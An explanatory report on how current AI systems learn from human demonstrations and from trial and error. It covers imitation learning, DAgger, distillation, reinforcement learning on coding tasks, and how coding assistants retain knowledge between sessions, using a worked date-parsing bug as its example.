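# Learning from human demonstrations and learning autonomously: how far current AI systems have come

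## What learning means here, and what a learner needs

In machine learning, a program acquires an ability from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants have learned a great deal in this sense, including how to translate, answer exam questions and write working code. People also learn by watching, trying things, noticing mistakes and keeping what worked, often without anyone preparing a lesson. How far current AI systems do the same is partly a question of evidence, which differs from one form of learning to the next, and partly a question of what counts as learning.

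### The date-parsing bug

In an invented example, a company keeps its invoicing program in a repository, which stores the code and a record of every change to it. The repository also holds tests, short pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result. One test fails because the program returns 4 March instead of 3 April for the date 03/04/2026 in a British customer's file. The company separately asks an employee in her first week and a coding assistant to fix the problem. The coding assistant is a language model inside software that lets it read, edit and run code. Neither the employee nor the assistant has seen the repository before.

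They go about it in much the same way. Each runs the test, finds the function that reads dates, sees that it takes the month first, and swaps the order. The British test now passes, but an American customer's test fails. Each looks further, finds that every customer record has a region setting, and makes the function use it. All the tests pass. A week later, a related bug comes in. Some customers get payment reminders on the wrong day because the reminder code reads dates with an old copy of the same function.

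The employee has a head start on this one. She will have forgotten some details, but she remembers where the region setting is and which mistake wasted an hour. She may also have learned that 03/04 is ambiguous wherever it appears.

What the assistant keeps from one session to the next depends on the software around the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, each session starts without the text of the one before. Knowledge carries over in two kinds of file, instructions that people write and notes that the assistant writes for itself. The notes are on by default in local sessions, but they are meant to leave out whatever the assistant could work out again from the code, and Anthropic lists debugging fixes among the things to skip. So the date fix would probably not be in them. A remark typed by the developer, such as that British customers always put the day first, would be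 more likely to be saved, because corrections are one of the four kinds of note the feature is for. Codex, OpenAI's rival product, has a similar feature that can record known pitfalls, though OpenAI's documentation page, *Memories*, lists it as off by default. The repaired code is the most likely thing to remain from the first task, and the assistant can reread it if something leads it there. Duke University's course page *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* advises students to rely on files in this way, using the conversation to discover facts and the project's files to store verified ones.

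The second bug matters because most tests of coding ability stop at the first. *SWE Context Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of related programming tasks for comparing coding systems, criticizes earlier tests for not assessing how a system reuses experience from one task to the next. The assistant's first repair shows its ability, but testing whether it learned anything from that repair requires a later, related bug.

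### Training and use

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training means that when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Developers and data workers first collect material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a standard format. Then comes pretraining. For a language model this means predicting the next fragment of a text, over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems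 don't learn and what to do about it*, write this kind of learning as a minimisation:

```
find the weights θ that minimise  E[ L( f_θ(x_in), x_target ) ]
```

Here x_in is the text so far, x_target is the fragment that actually comes next, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average over the whole collection. Training this way first requires the collection and a rule for cutting it into inputs and targets. The three researchers point out that producing both typically takes considerable human expertise.

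Fine-tuning on demonstrations applies the same arithmetic to a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. A demonstration is a recorded example of what to do, made by a person or by another model. For the date bug, it might be a command-by-command log of a programmer's whole repair. Training on that log makes the model more likely to produce the programmer's next step at each point.

Reinforcement learning works from scores. Developers set up an environment, for instance a copy of the repository with a terminal, and the model makes many attempts at the task in it. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The goal is usually written like this:

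```
find the behaviour π that maximises  E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]
```

The r's are the scores after each step, and γ, a number below 1, makes later scores count for less. In the date task, every step might score zero except the last, which earns 1 if all the tests pass. A reward from an automatic check like this is called verifiable. For work without such a check, such as writing a polite email, developers can use people's ratings of the outputs.

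All of this normally happens before release. When a customer gives the finished model a job, the weights stay the same, but the context, the text the model can read while it works, changes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how that text grows. The harness, the software around the model, sends it the user's request with instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running the tests. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for a single user request. The assistant's second try at the date function is better than its first because the text now includes the American customer's failed test.

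People also write and revise the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that engineers found Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so they added resets to the harness. A coding assistant can therefore get better at long tasks because an engineer learned something. It can also get better because developers gather feedback from users and fine-tune the model again, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a normal stage after release. In both cases, customers see the product improve, but the learning took place at the company.

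### Five parts, and who supplies them

In this report, learning means a change in what a system can do that comes from experience and is still there when a later task requires it. We divide it into five parts, as a working breakdown devised for this report and not an established taxonomy. Examples are the material a learner learns from, such as existing code or a colleague's demonstration. Tasks are what it attempts, and feedback is whatever shows how an attempt went. The fourth part is deciding what to learn and when, which includes choosing which events deserve attention and whether to watch, try or ask. The fifth is retention, which means keeping what was learned.

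For each part one can ask whether people supply it or the system does. The date-parsing bug gives these answers.

| Part | The new employee | The assistant's model, in training | The assistant, during the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | She finds most of them in the code; colleagues show her others | Developers collect and filter them | It searches the repository; people's instruction files add more |
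| Tasks | Her manager assigns the bug | Developers choose or build them | The user assigns the bug |
| Feedback | She runs tests that others wrote, and asks when unsure | Developers supply checks or ratings | It runs tests that others wrote |
| What to learn, and when | Largely her own decision | Developers decide | It selects what to note down, within the vendor's rules |
| Retention | Her memory, without special effort | The weights | The changed code and any notes; the context goes |

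Autonomous learning is learning in which the system itself finds its data, tasks and feedback, decides when to learn, and keeps the result. The table suggests that this is a matter of degree. The employee's learning was only partly autonomous, since her manager picked the task and somebody else wrote the tests. The assistant also showed some autonomy, since it found the region setting without anyone pointing to it.

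The five answers do not add up to a single score either. One system might invent its own exercises but forget them all by the next day, while another records everything its users say but never seeks out anything itself. Neither is obviously the more autonomous learner, and for most purposes it is more useful to know which part each one lacks.

Software and people can also share some of these parts. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a scheduled process called dreaming, which goes through an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns and tidies up the stored memories. The software does the selecting, but the company designed the process and the customer sets the degree of control.

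### Three hard cases

A strict reading of the definition of autonomous learning seems to rule out too much, since few human experts learned without teachers. On that reading, a child at school hardly learns autonomously at all, because teachers choose the examples, set and mark the exercises, and fix the timetable. O'Reilly's *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, an essay on the same difficulty, observes that a toddler might learn the basics of counting alone but probably not higher mathematics, and that even chess champions have coaches.

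Dupoux and colleagues treat being taught as a way of learning, in which the child contributes by how it handles the lesson. Children respond to cues such as a pointing finger or a direct gaze, give more weight to people they have reason to trust, and ask for help when they realise they do not understand. When a model is trained, by contrast, data scientists choose the reliable sources beforehand, and the model has no part in judging them. A surprising example does move the model's weights more than a familiar one, but this happens even when the example is false. Having a teacher does not make a learner less autonomous, as long as the learner has some say in what it takes from the lesson. The fair comparison for an AI system is therefore a person with teachers and colleagues, not a solitary discoverer.

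Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The number of examples can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Distillation saves people the labour of writing demonstrations, but the student does not find the examples itself. Developers typically choose the teacher, the questions and when to train, and the teacher's own ability rests on data that people selected earlier. The report adds that distillation cannot directly push the best models further, since it needs an existing teacher. A model that trains on its own successful attempts is harder to classify, because whether it learns without people depends on who set the tasks and who checked the results.

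A model can also improve within one conversation and forget afterwards. During the repair, the assistant looked for its own material, produced its own feedback by running the tests, and changed course after a failure. If the reminder bug had come up in the same session, the assistant would have been about as well prepared for it as the employee. In a new session a week later, most of that preparation is gone. By the definition above, this is adaptation, and it becomes learning only if something preserves the result for later sessions.

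The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Claude Code can run with a context window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so it can do a great deal of work before losing anything. Bolin explains that when a conversation in Codex grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a condensed version, which keeps only some of the experience. Dupoux and colleagues call current methods of adapting during use minor variations on a rigid system, and contrast them with children, who learn an entire language while already living in the world where they need it.

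### Has AI outsourced its learning?

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, working at Meta, argue that learning in current AI is outsourced to human experts, who gather the data, devise the training recipes and measure the results. They write that models learn "essentially nothing" after release, and that experts have to rebuild or adjust them when the world changes. They propose an architecture that would let an AI system do these jobs itself, but think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

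Their paper is an argument from how systems are built, with no new experiments, and it makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The outsourcing claim is mainly about who supplies the examples, tasks, feedback and decisions, while the "essentially nothing" claim is about retention. A company could automate the whole training pipeline and still ship a model that never changes in use, and an assistant could keep excellent records of tasks that people chose for it.

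The retention claim also depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the model alone, the claim is little more than a description of ordinary use, because the weights stay fixed. If the learner also includes the harness and saved notes, an experiment could refute the claim. The experiment would give the assistant the reminder bug once with last week's notes and once without, to see whether the notes help.

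## Learning by copying demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a system to produce the action a demonstrator took in the same situation. A log of a programmer repairing the date bug, for instance, is a list of pairs. The first half of each pair is the state, meaning everything she had seen and typed up to that moment, and the second half is the command she typed next. The model reads each state and assigns a probability to her command. Training then adjusts the weights to make this sum smaller:

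```
L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)
```

Here s_i is the i-th state in the recording, a_i is what the demonstrator did there, and π_θ(a_i | s_i) is the probability the model with weights θ gives that action. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one of 0.01 adds 4.6. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* that the formula contains no score for the outcome and that the model never sees what would have happened after a different command.

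Pretraining on human text and fine-tuning on worked solutions both minimise this sum. In pretraining, the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment, so every web page is a demonstration of how somebody continued a text. Recordings of coding work contain the output of programs as well as the demonstrator's commands. Developers leave that output out of the sum because the model will never have to produce it.

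### Who makes the demonstrations

In published work on coding assistants, the demonstrator is often a stronger model. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) started with 5,000 public recordings of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing bugs and used them to train versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Each recording covers the whole job, from finding the right file to submitting the repair, and can take 80 turns. The other models in their comparison learned from 491 to 8,447 recordings, which is very little data compared with a pretraining collection.

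Researchers can discard every recording whose repair fails the tests, but that was not enough. Some successful recordings show a model reading a file in small pieces over and over, and training on these made the habit worse. So the team wrote a filter that drops a recording if the same action occurs three times in a row, or a file-reading command 20 times in a row. They also limited the number of recordings of the same bug, because having too many had hurt performance in earlier work. People no longer had to type out demonstrations, but they still decided what a good one looks like, and other researchers had built the collection of bugs.

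According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, demonstrations of tasks such as using websites come either from people, who record them, or from stronger models, which follow workflows that people designed. They consider high-quality demonstrations hard to produce in large numbers and think the generated ones help only modestly. Dupoux and colleagues mention a similar possible shortage of good text for pretraining, a "data wall", but they attribute the concern to others and do not measure it.

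### How small errors add up

The sum above covers only states that the demonstrator reached. Once the model acts for itself, its own actions determine what it reads next. If it opens the wrong file, that file enters its context, and a competent programmer's recordings may include nothing similar, so another mistake becomes more likely.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let e be the chance of a mistake per step, averaged over the demonstrator's states, and let T be the number of steps. Suppose that every step spent off course costs one unit and that after one mistake the model never recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation for this case. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and it spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps:

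```
expected extra cost = Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1),   for t = 1 … T
                    ≈ e·T² / 2                          when e·T is small
```

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to about 4.9 units. The bound Ross and Bagnell proved is roughly twice as high, e·T², or 10 units, because mistakes need not be spread evenly over the run. For example, e would still be 0.001 if the chance of a mistake were 10% at the first step and zero after that. One run in ten would then be wrong for all 100 steps, for an average of 10 units per run. If the run doubles to 200 steps and e stays the same, the bound rises to 40. If mistakes did no lasting damage, they would add up to only e·T, or 0.1 units over the original 100 steps.

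This kind of drift appears in coding models. Lauffer and colleagues represented runs by a student model and its teacher as points in a mathematical space and found that the distance between the two grew as the runs went on. The model's earlier commands and reasoning stay in its context, so they can push it further off course even when it hasn't changed any code.

### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

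Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Train the learner on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those states, wrong turns included.
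4. Add the answers to the collection, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most u·T·e plus a constant, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If one mistake adds one unit, u is 1 and the main term for the example is 0.1 units, down from 10. If a mistake is impossible to undo, u can be as large as T, which brings the main term back to 10 units. Using 0.001 for e in both bounds also favors DAgger a little, because e in DAgger's bound is the error rate in the learner's own states, where the right action may be harder to predict.

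The method improved on earlier ones in a racing game, where a person supplied the answers, and in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program did. Its drawback is that someone has to be available throughout. For the date bug, a programmer would have to look at hundreds of half-finished bad repairs and give the best next command for each.

A teacher model can give more detailed feedback than a person could reasonably provide. In on-policy distillation, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) calls learning from self-generated mistakes, the student model makes an attempt and the teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Ordinary distillation uses text that the teacher wrote, so the student never practises on text containing its own errors. The feedback is also much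 denser than a test result, which gives one score for a whole attempt. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains that the teacher can even be a copy of the student with extra information, such as the correct answer or the error message from the attempt.

Lauffer and colleagues tested an intermediate version on coding. The student begins the repair, and at a random point in the first 30 turns the teacher takes over and finishes it. Training uses only the teacher's part, and only if the repair passes the tests. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the teacher found and fixed it. The resulting demonstration shows how to recover from 29 bad turns, which a recording of the teacher alone would not show.

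On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public code repositories, training on the mixed runs gave a relative improvement over training on complete teacher runs of 14% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for the 32-billion one. The larger model solved 40.0% of the problems. An earlier model of the same size, trained on a similar number of complete recordings, solved 36.4% when the team ran it, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so whether the new model did better depends on which measurement is used. Training the student on runs it had made entirely by itself could make it significantly worse, even when those runs succeeded.

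### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the T² result makes copying look worse than it is. That 2010 bound assumes a fixed error rate per step, whereas they fix the number of demonstrations. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same behaviour, so the error rate may fall as the task gets longer.

Their proof counts whole runs. Let p be the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. A run without a departure costs nothing extra, and a run with one costs at most T units, so the extra cost is at most p·T. In the example, p is at most 0.1, which gives 10 units again. But if the run doubles to 200 steps and p stays at 0.1, the cost is at most 20, where the older bound gave 40. They prove that p shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations and need not grow with T, provided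 that training uses the logarithmic penalty and that:

- the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state;
- the model is capable of representing the demonstrator's behaviour exactly;
- the same weights choose the action at every step.

Under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better on every problem. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between the learner's and the demonstrator's performance stayed roughly constant as runs got longer, once rewards were adjusted to make long and short runs comparable. But performance fell with length on a task that involved closing open brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complicated network.

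Language models use the logarithmic penalty and share their weights across steps. The other conditions seem unlikely to hold for coding. Two programmers will often fix the same bug differently, and when demonstrators vary like this, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² in the worst case. That worst case also applies to interactive methods, so variety alone would not explain why Lauffer and colleagues got better results from mixed runs. A more likely explanation is that a 7-billion-parameter model cannot reproduce everything its teacher does, although their experiment was not designed to distinguish between the two explanations.

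Corrections can also help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to copy but easy to make up for at the second step. DAgger solves it in a few runs because it can learn the correction and ignore the first step, while plain copying may need a great many demonstrations.

### What the recording leaves out

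A different problem arises when the demonstrator knew something that the recording omits. Suppose a colleague told the programmer that the region setting was in the customer records. Her log shows her opening the right file without searching for it. A model trained on many such logs learns to open a file without searching, even when it hasn't been told which file is the right one.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The recordings show which box she opened and what was in it, but not what she knew. The prize is in each box half the time, so the imitator reasonably gives each box a probability of ½ and picks one at random. But because every recorded choice led to a prize, it then wrongly predicts a prize with certainty,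 whichever box it picked.

When the demonstrator opens a box, her choice is good evidence of where the prize is. The model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an action that somebody took without the demonstrator's knowledge, the two cases are:

```
P( prize in box 1 | demonstrator opens box 1 )  =  1
P( prize in box 1 | do(open box 1) )            =  1/2
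```

The remedy is for the model to update on what it observes after acting, but not on its own choice of action. Calculating this correctly requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the demonstrator, and a log of commands doesn't contain that information, no matter how long it is.

Ortega and colleagues support the argument with a proof and a toy example, but they don't estimate how often language models make the mistake. They note that the problem shrinks when the observations reveal the missing fact. Coding is a fairly good case because the assistant can open the customer record and find the region setting. It would do worse if the fact existed only in an email it could not read. On-policy distillation calls for some caution for the same reason when the teacher has seen the answer, since its targets could steer the student towards steps that only make sense if the student knows the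 answer too.

### Can an imitator beat its teachers?

An imitator would seem unable to surpass whoever it copies. Dupoux and colleagues relay a broader concern that models cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge without interacting with an environment.

A small chess experiment, now mainly of historical interest, showed that a model can outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models only to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at a level of around 1500.

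This happened only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable option nearly every time. Suppose many players each find the best move in some position 60% of the time and scatter their other choices over different blunders. A model that samples from what it learned will also find the best move 60% of the time, but one that always plays its most probable move will find it every time, as if the players had voted. The gain came mostly from a few positions where a blunder would have seriously hurt the player's chances.

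A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers think these players' mistakes varied too little to cancel out, and they measured less variety in this group's moves. They say that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. They made up facts about fictional people and places, so that the facts could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data, and had simulated experts write about them. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. With enough experts, accuracy came close to 100% when each knew only a small part of the material, as long as they wrote mainly about the parts they knew.

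The hardest questions required joining a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another, so no single expert could answer them. The model got 34% right, against 20% for a shortcut based on which words tend to occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60%. A model trained by imitation can therefore contain more knowledge than any one of its sources, and can sometimes combine knowledge from several. A coding model that copies thousands of programmers might well fix a wider range of bugs than any one of them. But the demonstrations in this experiment already contained all the facts needed to answer the questions, and neither experiment shows a model inventing a technique that none of its demonstrators used. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

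### Trying other actions along the demonstrator's path

When good demonstrations are scarce, a model can learn more from each one through a method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues call early experience. At each state in a recording, the model proposes several actions that the demonstrator did not take. Software carries out each action and saves what happens next, such as an error message or a new web page, but nobody scores the results.

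They use the saved results in two ways. The first method trains the model to predict what follows each action, then fine-tunes it on the demonstrations as usual. In the second, the model compares the outcomes and writes an explanation of why the demonstrator's action was better, then trains on the explanation together with that action. In their shopping example, the demonstrator clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the model proposes a $30 red one. The model explains that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget, a lesson that also applies to other products.

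The researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on eight benchmarks. Both methods beat plain imitation for every model on every benchmark. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Plain imitation | Predicting outcomes | Explaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Simulated household | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | Simulated experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
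| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | Calling software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | Multi-step tool use | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (F1 score) | Answering by searching | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | Using websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The largest gain was on WebShop, where training a 3-billion-parameter model to predict outcomes raised its success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. On WebArena-Lite, the success rate stayed below 10% with every method. The reduced need for demonstrations is probably more important. Early experience with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation with the full set on WebShop, and half were enough to do so on ALFWorld.

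Seeing the real outcomes of alternative actions seems to matter. When the researchers had the 8-billion-parameter model write explanations of the demonstrator's actions without trying any alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. They suggest that such explanations can contain made-up facts, which training then reinforces.

With this method, the model learns only partly from its own mistakes. Each alternative starts from a state the demonstrator reached, so the model sees what one wrong step does but gets no practice in situations like the one in Lauffer's example, where the student was lost for 29 turns. The software also has to return to the same state before trying the next alternative. This is simple with a copy of a repository but much harder on a live website, where going back does not undo a submitted order.

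The team then applied reinforcement learning on three of the benchmarks with an automatic score. The models with early experience ended up scoring higher than those trained by imitation alone. Starting reinforcement learning without any demonstrations gave the worst results on all three, and training was unstable.

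## Learning by trial when people set the tasks and the tests

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a score instead of a demonstrator's answer. For coding assistants, that score usually comes from running tests. Developers don't need a recording of how to repair a bug, as long as they can tell whether a repair works.

### One training cycle

Suppose a developer turns the date bug into a training task. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a coding model, divides such a task into a description, an environment and a verifier. The description might be the customer's complaint. The environment is a copy of the repository from before the repair, with everything the program needs to run installed. The verifier runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, like the British customer's, fail before the repair and must pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests, like the American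 customer's, already pass and must keep passing. Swapping the day and the month makes the British customer's test pass but the American customer's fail, so it earns no reward.

Training on the task then goes like this:

1. Software starts several identical copies of the environment, each isolated from the others.
2. In each copy, the model works on the bug until it submits a repair or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
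3. The verifier runs the tests and gives the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't.
4. An algorithm compares the scores within the group.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The copies are then thrown away, and the model, now with slightly different weights, starts another task. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, describes this cycle at full scale in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Each attempt gets its own virtual machine with a complete development setup, and one cluster can start more than 500 of these machines per second. The model uses the same tools it has in the finished product, and it never trains on the same task twice.

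### From scores to weight changes

The Chinese company DeepSeek compares the attempts with a method called group relative policy optimization. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the central formula:

```
A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1 … r_G) ) / std(r_1 … r_G)
```

Here r_i is the score of the i-th attempt, G is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their scores. The result, A_i, is the attempt's advantage. Suppose that two of eight attempts at the date bug pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433:

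```
each pass:     (1 − 0.25) / 0.433  ≈  +1.73
each failure:  (0 − 0.25) / 0.433  ≈  −0.58
```

Every token in a passing attempt gets the same push of +1.73, including those the model produced while reading irrelevant files. The pushes on useless steps should cancel out over many groups, since such steps appear in failed attempts too. DeepSeek's full method also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an attempt's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

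A success counts for more when it is rare. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven pass, each of them gets +0.38. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A near miss and complete nonsense both score 0, so the formula can't use the difference between them. When a model solves a task 1% of the time, the chance of at least one pass in eight attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, so roughly twelve in thirteen groups of eight attempts teach it nothing.

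Developers therefore match the tasks to the model. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), researchers let the starting model try the tasks first and removed those that were too easy or too hard. Reinforcement learning on the rest raised the score of a model with 30 billion weights from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a collection of real bugs in several programming languages. Because the score fluctuated, its peak slightly overstates the method's benefit.

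Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation because doing so can magnify trivial differences. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but a small penalty for long runs leaves four with a score of 1.00 and four with 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had passed and four had failed. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.005 in the first case and ±0.5 in the second.

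### The first public results

Two projects from early 2025 made this kind of training widely known. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a large pretrained model, without fine-tuning on demonstrations. The model practised on questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Rules checked whether the final answer was right and whether the response was in the required format, but the reasoning in between was not scored. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its reasoning and tried alternatives.

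Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of more than five million answers. Dupoux and colleagues count the need for so many attempts among the main weaknesses of learning by action.

People also supplied the questions. DeepSeek's data for reinforcement learning included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 real bugs with tests. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the final model, DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning it on thousands of demonstrations. Models generated most of that text, but human annotators had rewritten the examples that set its style.

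Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, applied reinforcement learning to real software repairs without running any code. They scored each of the model's repairs from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matched a human developer's repair, and gave −1 for a badly formatted answer. This let them draw on about 11 million pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) without building an environment for each. They also tried giving 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, but two correct repairs are rarely identical, so the average score stayed close to zero and the model had little to learn from.

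Scoring by resemblance would penalize a programmer who fixed the date bug and also removed the duplicate function in the reminder code, because the result would differ from the original repair. The trained model, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote 500 candidate repairs per problem and selected one, but only 33.6% with 20 candidates. Later coding models score much higher and mostly learn from tests.

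### What developers disclose about newer models

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the fullest account of how tasks are made. The team splits each pull request it takes from GitHub into the buggy code, the fix and the tests. A software agent then builds an environment and a verification script, which must distinguish the buggy version from the fixed one. The team also uses models and fixed rules to put new bugs into working programs. It keeps a bug only if existing tests fail because of it and pass again once it is removed. This second method produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages.

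Qwen's training also began with demonstrations. A larger Qwen model produced them by working through tasks in six harnesses, and the team discarded runs that failed or contained malformed commands. Skills learned in one harness carried over only weakly to another, even though the underlying job was the same. The team then applied reinforcement learning on tasks that were not used in fine-tuning. During that stage, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130.

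Other developers report similar methods. Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 code tasks, including real GitHub issues with solutions scored by unit tests, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers use agents to rebuild repositories as environments, and warn that when this is done carelessly, some environments never run the intended tests. The developers combine reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from several teacher models.

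Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an existing open model. It trained the model further on text that was mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks chosen to resemble what its customers ask for. On Cursor's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's tests and 73.0% according to its developers. Composer 2's lead there is therefore either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which Kimi K2.5 score is used. The gain can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because the model also had extra pretraining.

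In these projects, people no longer have to prepare every task by hand. The raw material is still mostly programs, bug reports and tests that people wrote for their own purposes, and the developers decide what to keep. Sometimes models write the tests as well. For short programming questions, the Qwen team had models propose tests and kept those on which the most independently written solutions agreed. This saves human labour, but if most of the solutions read 03/04 as 4 March when the question meant 3 April, a wrong test could be kept.

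Programming is unusually well suited to learning by trial because a repository is easy to copy and often comes with tests. Dupoux and colleagues point out that natural settings rarely provide well-specified rewards.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Training can reinforce an attempt only if it passes, so the model might only learn to do more often what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this by giving a model K tries at each task and counting the task as solved if any try succeeds. If the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

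An invented example with two tasks shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions:

| | Task A, one try | Task B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model succeeds four times as often on a single try, but it can no longer solve task B. Over repeated tries, the untrained model almost always solves task A and solves task B in 87% of cases.

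In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models and found that the trained models did better with few tries, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. *ProRL*, published the following month, reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training, and reported that its trained model solved problems the base model never did.

More recently, Cursor's researchers tracked both the average score and the best score over K tries while training Composer 2, a coding model, with reinforcement learning. Both scores rose on tasks kept out of training. The researchers conclude that, in their setting, the training also widened the range of problems the model could solve, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always narrows that range. However, this is one company's result on its own model, and even with a gain at one value of K, the model from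 before reinforcement learning might still catch up at a much larger K.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that agents trained on human-written issues and tests mostly learn to replay and refine the way people develop software, rather than discover new classes of problems and solutions. They say this to motivate their own method, in which the model creates the tasks. Dupoux and colleagues are less sceptical and credit learning by action with the ability to find truly novel solutions through search.

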